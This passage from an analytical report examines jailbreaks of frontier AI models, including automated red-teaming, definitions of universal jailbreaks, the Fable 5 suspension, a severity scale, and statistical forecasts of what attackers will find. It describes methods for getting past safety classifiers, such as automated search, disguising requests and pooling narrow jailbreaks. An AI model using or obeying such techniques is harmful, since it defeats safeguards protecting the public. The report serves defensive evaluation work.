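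Still, a novice would probably lose more than these figures suggest. For every jailbreak and test, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result. No single way was best more than about a fifth of the time, and always using the same one would have lost several percentage points on most jailbreaks. A novice doesn't know which answers are right, so they couldn't tell which way of asking worked best.

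Errors also add up over a long task. Suppose an attacker needs ten correct answers in a row, and Opus 4.6 answers each as accurately as it did on the gene cloning test. The chance of getting all ten right is 74% without a jailbreak and 4% with one. With its accuracies on the weapons-related knowledge test, the chance falls only from 34% to 27%. These estimates apply best to a novice, since an expert could catch some of the mistakes. They are consistent with a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals carried out multi-step biology research tasks. Nine jailbreaks cut its scores by 40% on average, with losses ranging from 2% to 76%. Zhu and colleagues caution that a skilled attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better to such tasks.

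One jailbreak in their set, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, largely avoided this loss on the question-and-answer tests. The method, from the AI Security Institute, uses an automated search to find text that gets past a classifier. It got between 92% and 100% of the harmful test requests through Anthropic's classifiers and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5% of its original level. Running the search takes resources and skill, but Zhu and colleagues did not tailor its output to each question. If someone posted text like this, a novice could in principle use it about as well as the person who found it, until the developer blocked it.

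### Software in place of skill

A novice might not need to adapt a jailbreak if an AI model can do it for him. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attacking models' refusals. Each attacking model then used four methods that imitate human jailbreakers, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

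More capable attackers succeeded more often, almost in proportion to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success against a particular target depended on the gap in capability between the two models. With *S* as the success rate, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to each target:

ln(*S* / (1 − *S*)) = *a* + *b* × (attacker's capability − target's capability)

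In this formula, *a* and *b* are constants for the target, and this *a* is unrelated to the one in the formula for *E*(*r*). The curve is S-shaped. An attacker at least as capable as its target usually does well, and its success falls quickly once the target is more capable. A few early Llama models resisted attack much better than the curve predicts, so extra safety training can partly make up for a target being less capable than its attacker.

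Software that uses one model to attack another helps a novice most against older models. He needs an attacking model whose refusals he can remove, which in practice means an open-weight one. If open models trail the best hosted models by six to twelve months, the newest hosted models will usually be stronger than any attacker he can run. But a hosted model that stays in service becomes easier to attack as open models improve. Panfilov and colleagues expect human red-teamers to become less effective against future models, since people's abilities stay roughly fixed. That would narrow an expert's advantage over a novice with good software.

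Using software as the attacker also has drawbacks. An attacker that starts afresh on each question may leave many blocked requests in the developer's logs. Two of the four methods Panfilov and colleagues used were among those that reduced accuracy the most in tests by Nikolić and colleagues. An AI attacker may therefore get a novice past the refusal but leave him with a wrong answer, and he would have no easy way to notice the error.

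Software can also search for a universal jailbreak once and then reuse it. When Timm and colleagues let software combine public techniques at random, it found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1,000 tries each. When an expert guided the combinations, it found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini in 500 tries each. Expertise raised the success rate about 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini, and the expert's jailbreaks more often worked in several domains. But the random search was cheap on both models, so someone attacking a weakly protected model could do without the expert. They would still need similar software, which took considerable expertise to build.

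A user with a packaged tool, such as the one Trim advertised on a Russian-language forum, doesn't even need to run a search. Anthropic tested a tool of this kind in its virus-planning trial and found no clear benefit, but the result might differ for a jailbreak that barely reduces the model's accuracy or for a more capable model.

### What passes from the finder to the user

A posted jailbreak gives a novice the finder's discovery, which may be nearly all he needs against a model that relies on refusal training. If the text works unchanged on every question, it is reasonable to treat him as if he had found the jailbreak himself, at least until the developer fixes it. The 2023 jailbreaks came close to working this way.

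A posted jailbreak does not give an unskilled user the finder's ability to repair it when it stops working or adapt it to a question that the classifiers still block. AI attackers can supply some of this ability, mainly against models weaker than themselves. The user also does not learn from the post how to recognise a wrong answer. Better models make fewer mistakes when jailbroken, so a novice's disadvantage may shrink even if safeguards stay the same.

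Testers could therefore vary their estimate of the chance that a jailbreak works for a novice according to the safeguard and the post. The chance may be close to one for a recent prompt against refusal training alone, and is probably close to zero for an old public prompt against strong classifiers. A fresh jailbreak for a model with classifiers is the hardest case to estimate, because none of these studies tested novices with such a post. Having an expert use the jailbreak instead gives a cautious estimate, which overstates the danger from a novice to the extent that the jailbreak needs adapting.

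## Counting a universal jailbreak as the failure of a safeguard

A posted jailbreak helps unskilled readers most when it works on any request without changes. Many developers and testers therefore treat a universal jailbreak as a failure of the safeguard, and a narrow one as an ordinary defect to fix.

The rule follows from the collective attacker model. If someone posts a trick that gets a model to answer one question about one toxin, it helps only readers with the same question. A technique that works on most questions about toxins is useful to anyone who wants to misuse the subject, so people have more reason to share it, and a stranger who finds it is more likely to be able to use it for his own plans.

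Whether one post is enough for a long project also depends on the jailbreak's breadth. Suppose an attacker needs answers to *k* particular questions, and a technique unlocks each with an independent probability *q*. His chance of getting them all is *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. With ten questions, that is about one in ten million for a technique that works on 20% of requests, 6% for one that works on 75%, and 60% for one that works on 95%. Real attackers have better odds, since they can reword a refused question or find a missing step elsewhere, and a technique that unlocks one question is more likely to unlock related ones. Still, a novice with a narrow jailbreak will usually get stuck early and need another post to continue.

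Testers also have a practical reason not to fail a system for having any jailbreak at all. Every system would fail, and nobody could use the result to tell a well-protected model from a weak one. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks that are not universal. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof concerns whether a successful prompt exists, and does not show how long anyone would need to find it.

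### Definitions in use

When Anthropic tested its first classifiers in 2025, it looked for a technique that obtained detailed, accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain and left the model's abilities intact. Its later wording is less specific about how many questions a technique must work on. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that reliably obtains forbidden answers regardless of the question. Participants try to get answers to harmful biology questions that Anthropic provides, and they earn more for more detailed and accurate answers. In its June 2026 post on Fable 5's return, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as a prompt that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors".

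For their leaderboard, Timm and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate is above 75% in at least one of five domains.

| Who | How many requests it must unlock | Subjects | What the answers must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The majority in a domain | One domain | Detailed and accurate, with the model's ability preserved |
| Anthropic's bounty, March 2026 | A wide range, with no set share | Biological threats | Detailed; graders also weigh accuracy |
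| Anthropic, June 2026 | An entire class of harmful behaviors | Hacking, in the case of Fable 5 | Harmful |
| FAR.AI, July 2026 | More than 75% in at least one domain | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, hacking | Harmful |
| UK AI Security Institute | Consistent success; its GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every hacking request that OpenAI had flagged | Hacking, in its tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Harmful and accurate, as one of its researchers puts it |
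| OpenAI's bounty | Graders apply criteria that participants cannot see | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Graders apply criteria that participants cannot see |

Because of these differences, the same system can pass under one definition and fail under another. Suppose the best jailbreak for a chatbot gets full-quality answers to 60% of biology requests and 30% of hacking requests. The safeguard has failed in biology by Anthropic's 2025 definition, but not by FAR.AI's, because neither rate is above 75%. Now suppose the jailbreak gets answers to 80% of biology requests but makes the model reason so badly that most of them are wrong. If the graders accept harmful answers without checking their accuracy, the safeguard fails by FAR.AI's definition but not by Anthropic's.

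Whether a jailbreak passes a threshold on the raw success rate also depends on how often the model answers plain requests. If a model already answers 30 of 100 harmful requests without a jailbreak, the jailbreak needs to unlock only 46 of the other 70 to get past 75%. A jailbreak with the same success rate on refused requests would reach only about 66% on a model that refuses all 100 plain requests.

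The choice of subjects can change whether a real model passes. Timm and colleagues' expert-guided search found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 only in domains other than biology, so a tester who cared only about biology could have passed the model on those results. If Timm and colleagues had required a jailbreak to succeed in three domains, they would have counted fewer, especially among those from random search, which tended to work in only one. Other disputes, such as the one over Pliny's claim about Fable 5, are about whether to use the word "jailbreak" at all.

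### Pooling narrow jailbreaks

All these definitions concern one technique at a time, but people who share jailbreaks share many of them. If an attacker can have the best jailbreak that anyone has posted, he can have the second-best and the tenth-best as well. Suppose that each of *n* narrow jailbreaks unlocks a share *q* of requests, and that which requests one unlocks has nothing to do with which requests the others unlock. Together they unlock

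coverage = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each jailbreak independently covers 20% of requests, four of them cover 59%, seven cover 79%, and ten cover about 89%. None of the ten would count as universal under any definition in the table, but four together would cover a majority of requests, and seven would pass FAR.AI's 75% threshold. A developer could truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak even if a forum had shared enough partial ones to cover as many requests.

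Independence is the doubtful part of this calculation. Jailbreaks for the same model often exploit the same weakness, so the second one may unlock mostly what the first already did. Suppose that only a share *s* of requests is open to any narrow jailbreak, and the rest resist them all. Each jailbreak still covers a share *q* of all requests, so within the open part it covers *q*/*s*, and the formula becomes

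coverage = *s* × (1 − (1 − *q*/*s*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

If half of all requests resist every narrow jailbreak, ten jailbreaks that each work on 20% of requests would together cover just under 50%, and a hundred more would add almost nothing. Anthropic observed in February 2026 that many known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, which suggests that real collections behave somewhat like this.

The leaderboard offers some support for the assumption that different jailbreaks unlock the same requests. Across ten combinations of model and domain, random search and expert guidance tended to do well on the same combinations, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the experts sharpened attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed and did not find different ones. But the correlation doesn't show that the attacks succeeded on the same individual requests.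 Two jailbreaks could each succeed on 20% of biology requests and still unlock entirely different ones, so overlap remains more a plausible assumption than a measured fact.

Pooling also makes more work for the user. A novice with ten narrow jailbreaks doesn't know which of them will work on his next question. If he tries them in random order and each works 20% of the time, he makes about 4.5 attempts per question on average. Over the 36 questions in the earlier example, he makes about 160 attempts, nearly 130 of which fail, and still has no answer to about four questions. Someone with one reliable technique makes only 36 requests. Each failure may also bring the novice closer to a ban.

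Software can try each jailbreak in turn, and readers can learn from the comments under a post which one suits which subject. The blocked requests still appear in the developer's logs, although an attacker could spread them over several accounts. An attacker's risk of being detected while using pooled jailbreaks therefore depends on how closely the developer watches those logs.

A developer can also repair jailbreaks one by one. Suppose people post a new narrow jailbreak every two days, and each works on 20% of requests. If the developer takes 12 days to repair each one, six work at any time, and together they cover 74% of requests if they are independent. If repair takes two days, only one works at a time, so coverage is 20%. Timm and colleagues argue that jailbreaks that are easy to find by automated search are also easy to patch, because the same search gives developers examples to learn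 from. That is probably true of combinations of well-known techniques, but the argument gives little reason to expect the same of private jailbreaks that a group has collected and never posted.

These replies weaken the pooling objection most when an attacker needs many answers from a hosted model that its developer monitors closely and repairs quickly. They weaken it much less when he needs only a few. With three independent narrow jailbreaks, he has an even chance of getting a single answer in at most three attempts. This is consistent with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that more limited jailbreaks aimed at high-risk domains are still dangerous.

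In a stronger form of pooling, people combine narrow techniques into one prompt. Timm and colleagues note that a jailbreak usually uses several techniques together. Some carry the harmful request, some make the model more willing to comply, and some disguise the text. A forum could therefore hold all the parts of a universal jailbreak before anyone has put them together, and blocking one part might leave the others usable in a new combination. This may be the better reason for a developer to take narrow jailbreaks seriously.

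A developer could measure pooling directly by running every currently working jailbreak on a fixed set of harmful requests and counting the requests that at least one of them unlocks. That count would overstate what a novice can do, since a novice may not have every jailbreak or the patience to try them all, but it would show whether the collection was approaching the reach of a universal jailbreak. The developer would also need to know about narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic's paid bounty is aimed at universal ones, so someone who finds a trick for two or three biology questions has little financial reason to report it there.

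### Amazon's finding and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 raised the question of whether a narrow jailbreak could count as a failure. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found that Fable 5 would identify a number of software vulnerabilities if they presented the work as ordinary code repair. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

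According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called US officials on the night of Thursday, June 11 to share its report. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. The officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

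At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive that applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

Anthropic argued that this jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new, though it did not claim that Fable 5 was free of jailbreaks. In its statement that evening, the company said that the vulnerabilities were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of one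 narrow potential jailbreak, and warned that the same standard would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

By June 30 Anthropic had run a fuller comparison and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders need AI models to answer. Techzine also judged the jailbreak minor at most, though it acknowledged knowing very little about the specifics.

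A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the company could have avoided the directive by moving to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An administration official said that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On that reasoning, it matters little that weaker models could give the same answers, because the concern is what else a stronger model might have produced under the jailbreak.

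Anthropic's comparison does not fully address that worry. It shows that the answers in Amazon's report were available elsewhere, but to learn how much the technique could unlock, a tester would also have to try it on vulnerabilities that only Fable 5's underlying model could find. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its public account compares models only on the vulnerabilities in the report. The technique also produced exploit code in one answer. Anthropic lists exploit development among the uses it expects Fable 5 to block, in the list of safeguards it published after the model's return. The safeguard therefore let through an answer of a kind it was meant to stop, even if that answer was worth little to an attacker.

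The government's reasoning is harder to assess, because officials explained it anonymously and the directive gave no details of the concern. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the jailbreak was universal under any definition in the table. The government seems to have acted on a different test, which a sufficiently capable model fails if its safeguards have even one hole. That test makes some sense under the collective model, since other people could have found a hole that Amazon found within about two days. But if Anthropic is right that every safeguard has such holes, no model that capable could pass.

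On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier that blocks the reported technique. Anthropic says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, a government body considered even the safeguards that had led to the suspension strong.

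### Rating severity on a scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of a common standard. Developers could not agree on which jailbreaks to repair first, and governments had no agreed point at which to act. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. Anthropic published an early version, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in early July.

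The scale has four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the jailbreak gives an attacker, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon it could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools he already has | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
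| Breadth | How many distinct tasks or targets the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many tasks and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort and skill needed to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

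Raters add the four scores and convert the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters can raise the calculated level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

Unlike a zero on the other axes, a zero for capability gain ends the rating at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, since no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Going by Anthropic's account, the jailbreak Amazon found would also rate CJS-0. Officials who thought it could unlock more would have given it a higher score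 for capability gain, so the scale would have shown where the two sides disagreed but not who was right.

### Scoring a public and a confidential jailbreak

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4 to one of its examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks. The prompt scores highly for breadth because it works on many tasks, and it gets full marks for discoverability because anyone can find it. To reach the top level, it must also score well overall on capability gain and ease of weaponization.

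If a trusted researcher had found the same prompt after months of specialist work and told no one but the developer, only the discoverability score would change, falling from full marks to zero. Capability gain and breadth would stay the same because the prompt unlocks the same answers. Ease of weaponization would also stay the same, because raters score it from the point where an attacker already has the technique.

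| Axis | Publicly shared | Known only to a trusted reporter and the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | The same |
| Breadth | High | The same |
| Ease of weaponization | High | The same |
| Discoverability | Full marks | 0 |
| Result | CJS-4 | A lower total, which raters may round up in level but not down |

If the four axes carry equal weight, the confidential jailbreak loses a quarter of the maximum total score. It would still rank as serious, and raters could return it to CJS-4 if, for example, the developer couldn't fix it quickly.

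Adding the scores keeps a dangerous jailbreak from looking harmless just because it is secret. In the earlier chain of probabilities, a jailbreak that nobody else can obtain does not raise an attacker's chance of success. Adding is more cautious because a confidential jailbreak may leak, or other people may find something similar. If either happens, raters have to score the jailbreak again.

The score reflects the collective attacker model through its discoverability axis, which measures whether an attacker can obtain a technique, regardless of their own skill at finding one. But the axis covers only the technique under review, not how many people are looking for others like it.

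Anthropic allows raters to raise a jailbreak's level if it combines with other open findings to create a materially worse risk. Without this adjustment, a collection of narrow jailbreaks would look mild. Suppose, for illustration, that each level is five times as serious as the one below. One critical (CJS-4) jailbreak would then be as serious as 125 at CJS-1, and a forum with ten CJS-1 jailbreaks would seem to pose less than a tenth of its danger. That may be right if the ten overlap heavily, but not if together they unlock most of what the critical one does. Leaving the adjustment to raters' judgment is reasonable for a draft, but two raters could reach very different levels for the same collection.

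Raters can also raise the level when a single answer is severe enough by itself, such as one revealing a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. This weakens the rule that only universal jailbreaks count as failures, at least for hacking, where one answer may be all an attacker needs.

### What happened to the draft

The draft quickly drew criticism. Resilient Cyber compared it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gives people a common language, but many organisations have also used it to decide which flaws to fix first. It works poorly for that purpose because it does not record whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Resilient Cyber cites research that found fixing flaws by CVSS severity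 alone was no better than choosing at random, and notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced repair rules based on CVSS.

A jailbreak scale could have the same gap. The same technique creates very different dangers when used on a customer service chatbot and on a model that controls a company's live servers, but none of the four axes directly measures what the model can reach. The author also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale that developers run for their own models. He would prefer an independent body, and suggests the security organisation OWASP, which is developing a rival scale. He is a founding member of that project, and Anthropic is also represented among its founders.

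Techzine worried instead that Anthropic was writing rules that others would later have to follow. In July, it pointed out that OpenAI was not among the partners working on the draft and predicted that Chinese developers would ignore a US framework.

By November, the Frontier Model Forum had taken up the same task. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the Forum's version 1.0 as a CVSS-style rating system that grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easily people can deploy it. These measures closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes, which suggests that the Forum may have started from the company's draft. The Forum is accepting comments until December 21, so the wording may still change.

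OpenAI, the developer missing in July, is a member of the Forum. However, members do not have to publish their ratings, and they would still be rating jailbreaks of their own models. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework covers hacking. Developers still have no common scale for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic's case for counting only universal jailbreaks is based on the length of an attacker's project.

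## Estimating from a limited test what a whole population will find

A developer can rate a jailbreak only after somebody has found it. Before a release, only testers are looking, usually a few hundred people at most, for a few weeks. Afterwards, millions of people can use the model for months. Testers often find no jailbreaks, but the developer still has to extrapolate from their results to estimate what users will find.

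### Hundreds of people and thousands of hours

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early Anthropic test. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants, including professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers, and offered up to $15,000 per report. Each participant had to find a single method that would get a classifier-guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No method in the 113 reports got the model to answer all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

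Sharma and colleagues estimate that only 183 of the people invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The researchers estimated the hours participants spent from usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so their headline figure of over 3,000 hours is close to the lower bound. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate. The system was also unusually strict, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too high a rate for a real product.

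Sharma and colleagues allowed for one person combining several jailbreaks. Counting all of one person's reports together, the most successful red-teamer got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to only six of the ten questions. The result is more worrying if reports from different people are also combined, as in the collective attacker model. If half the usual detail counts as success, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so someone with all 113 reports would have had a working method for each question. Many of the answers were probably of limited use, because the most successful red-teamers mainly reworded questions as harmless ones or drew out very long answers that scored well with the automated grader.

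In the later public challenge, 339 people got past the first question and four passed all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours and that they averaged 50.

That average leaves out everyone who gave up. If the other 335 people had spent only five hours each, participants would have put in about 1,875 hours, or roughly 470 for each success. A figure like 470 is a better starting point for estimating how many jailbreaks a large public will find, because the public will also include many people who fail. The 33 hours are more useful for estimating how soon the first jailbreak could appear, since many people can search at the same time.

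### Later classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that further testing of Anthropic's classifiers exposed weaknesses that earlier testing had missed. Some attackers scattered a request through harmless text, and others had the model disguise its answer. The researchers responded with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. They then reduced the computation needed by having a small model screen all traffic first, and later added signals from inside the guarded model.

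The table compares these systems with the earlier tests. A success in the third column means that one method got answers to every question in the test.

| System | Effort | Successes | Time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prototype | About 4,720 hours by 183 active people | None | |
| Public challenge | 339 people passed the first question | Four | 33 hours or more, 50 on average |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 queries | Four | 27 hours on average |
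| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 queries | One | 100 hours |
| Cheaper version with a first screening | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some | Not reported |
| Final version | More than 1,700 hours | None | |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The four successes against separate classifiers and the one against the combined classifier needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. For the last two rows, Cunningham and colleagues report that no answers were about as detailed as an unguarded model's. They also changed the questions and the payments over the course of the tests.

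For a finer comparison, the testers counted every jailbreak that got answers to more than five of the eight questions. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the combined one, about half the rate. With so few jailbreaks, the difference could be due to chance. If the combined classifier had been no better than the separate ones, the testers would have expected to find about four, and they would still have found two or fewer about one time in five.

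Results for the cheaper version depended heavily on who was testing. Bounty participants found no method that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions, but expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using substantial effort and automated tools. A developer relying on the bounty alone would have overestimated the system's robustness. Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and how much that shows likewise depends on how good those testers were.

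### What finding nothing can rule out

Suppose that people find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of λ per hour of searching. The chance of finding none in *H* hours is then *e*<sup>−λ*H*</sup>. If λ were more than about 3/*H*, that chance would be below 5%, so after a fruitless search testers can be 95% confident that

λ < −ln(0.05) / *H* ≈ 3 / *H*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 4,720 hours in Sharma and colleagues' test, it gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. Based on this test, if 2,000 equally skilled members of the public spent an hour each, the chance that at least one of them found a jailbreak could be anywhere from zero to 72%.

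The formula wrongly treats all hours as equal. Nobody finished the public challenge in under 33 hours, so 2,000 people who each tried for an hour and then gave up might have achieved nothing. But if people post their partial methods, their separate hours begin to add up as if one person had worked them all.

An expert also achieves far more in an hour than a beginner. The rise from minutes to six hours in the UK AI Security Institute's tests is good evidence of stronger safeguards, because the institute's methods have presumably improved too. But six hours is a small fraction of the time Anthropic's participants spent, even allowing for different models and subjects. The institute's testers can have inside access, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider would probably need longer, so the testers' times are a cautious basis for estimating how long the public will take.

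Public competitions involve a group of people closer in size to a real population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one in which participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks. These were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, but they show how often a crowd can succeed when each person needs only one trick that works in one situation.

### Sampling from a hundred million variants

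Software can try many more attacks than people can, but still only a small fraction of the possible ones. The 67 techniques that Timm and colleagues collected for their leaderboard combine into more than 100 million variants. The researchers drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining variants on all 72 requests in the domain and applied their 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

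| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert variants | Cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 each |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 each |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,200 in any one domain, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,200 in any one domain, if one exists |

The $58 and $278 are averages, the money spent on the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one, but must confirm that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore estimated the cost for someone who tries variants in random order, drops the unpromising ones early and stops at the first one confirmed. Depending on the domain, this would cost $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology the search found nothing on either model.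 These figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

The $14,200 comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random variants works, the share that would work is probably below 0.3%. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so a very large number of working variants could remain. A determined group could afford to look for one, and if its members posted it, others could use it without paying for a search.

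The automated graders may also have hidden some successes. When Timm and colleagues checked them against human judgments, the graders had missed 23.6% of real successes overall and about a third of those in biology. If they missed successes evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and fail the 75% threshold. The misses were evidently not always even, since the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it seems that none exist. The results for the strongest models seem less affected, since human reviewers ultimately found no successful jailbreaks among 200 answers sampled from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

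Leaving out adaptive attacks is a larger limitation. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that fixed disguises got a harmful answer from Fable 5 in 0.04% of attempts, while an adaptive search succeeded on 5.02% of requests. These were single answers on all kinds of harmful subjects, many of which Fable 5's classifiers do not cover, so the 5.02% does not contradict FAR.AI's result. It does suggest that fixed prompts can miss most of what a patient attacker would get.

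A later round of the same study added Fable 5.1. Across two kinds of attack that all the models faced, the success rate was 8.19% against Fable 5.1 and 2.72% against Fable 5. The researcher used a newer attacking model in the later round, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, developers should be careful about assuming that a new model is at least as hard to jailbreak as the one their testers studied. The adaptive attacks that worked usually did so within one or two revisions, so running the same software for longer would probably have added little.

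### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only successes and failures gives very little information when every attempt fails. But some failures come closer to success than others, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict rare successes. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that it usually refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability and measure it even when it is far too small for a harmful answer to appear in an ordinary test.

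Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. It is roughly what the best of *n* queries would have. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues give each query a score

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

where *p* is its elicitation probability. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

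ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

They estimate *a*, which is negative, and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. Solving for the probability gives

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>, with *C* = *e*<sup>*b*/*a*</sup> and *k* = −1/*a*

Suppose the best of 1,000 test queries has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer and the tenth best has a 0.01% chance. Testers who sent each query once would almost certainly see only refusals. But −ln *Q* falls from 9.2 for the tenth best query (one in 100) to 6.9 for the best (one in 1,000), a drop of a quarter for a tenfold increase in *n*. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the best of 100,000 queries will have about a 2% chance of success, and the best of 10 million about 11%.

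Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is much easier than determining whether a whole answer would help somebody.

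This fits the collective attacker model closely. A person working alone sends whatever queries he thinks of, most of which have almost no chance of working. Someone who reads a forum can repeatedly send the best query that anyone there has found. If each attempt has a 2% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 87% of the time, though an attacker who kept repeating a blocked request might lose his account first.

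The forecasts assume that the public's queries are like the testers' queries, only more numerous. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries adjust to the model, which would make the forecasts too low. A forecast for one harmful answer is also little help in predicting a universal jailbreak, which has to work on many requests. The method is most useful for warning a developer that a model with clean test results is close to failing, and it gives much weaker grounds for declaring a model safe.

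### From red-team hours to an estimate of harm

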